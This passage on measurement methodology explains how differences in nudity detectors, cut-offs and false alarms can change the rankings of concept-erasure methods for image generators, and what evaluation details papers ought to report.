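Detectors tend to agree on which of two methods is better when the methods' failure rates are far apart, because only a large difference in recall would reverse the order. If method A fails on 10% of images and method B on 8%, a detector will rank A as better when its recall on A's images is below 80% of its recall on B's. If A fails on 40% and B on 4%, its recall on A's images would have to be less than a tenth of its recall on B's.

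Detectors can differ greatly in recall or definition. In Zhu's explicit-prompt test, the whole-image detector flagged half as many of the base model's images as NudeNet did and about a third as many of ESD's, but 23% more of UCE's. This widened ESD's lead over UCE, but the same shift would have reversed the order if UCE had been slightly ahead under NudeNet.

False alarms matter most for the best methods, because they can outnumber the true failures. In an invented example, method A replaces nude figures with people in swimwear and leaves nudity in 1% of images. Method B replaces them with empty rooms and leaves nudity in 2%. The detector catches 80% of the true failures for both methods, but it also wrongly flags 3% of A's clean images and 0.2% of B's. The measured failure rates are about 3.8% for A and 1.8% for B, so B scores better even though it fails twice as often. *TEA* reports false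 alarms of this kind from NudeNet on images of clothed people.

A score that counts images without the expected subject as successes also favours some methods over others. In *TEA*'s tests on up to ten erased celebrities, a face detector found a face in only 66% to 74% of ESD's images, compared with more than 98% of UCE's, so such a score favours ESD.

### What papers should report

*TEA* and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* reach opposite conclusions about UCE and SAFREE, even though both tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Ring-A-Bell prompts and the same detector, NudeNet.

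| Paper | NudeNet cut-off | UCE flagged | SAFREE flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TEA* | 0.6 | 21.5% | 76.6% |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* | 0.8 | 53.2% | 8.9% |

The different cut-offs can't explain this alone, because a stricter cut-off can only lower the rate on a given set of images, and UCE's rate is more than twice as high in the paper with the stricter one. The papers' percentages also imply different numbers of prompts, and the researchers may have set up UCE or SAFREE differently. Papers therefore need to publish the exact prompts, the detector, the cut-off, and the settings of every rival method, including the target wording and the anchor.

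To show that a ranking of methods doesn't depend on one detector, researchers can score the same images with a second detector of a different kind and publish both sets of rates. They should also report separately the images that lack the expected subject. If the two leading methods are close, the most useful addition is human labels for a random sample of each method's images, with the detector's recall and false-positive rate calculated separately for each method.

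Papers should also report how certain the ranking is. One way is to draw prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, rank the methods again, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often each method comes first. On Zhu's I2P images, RECE would finish ahead of ESD under NudeNet in roughly 80% of such draws if the two models fail on unrelated prompts, so it would be more accurate to call them tied than to rank one above the other.
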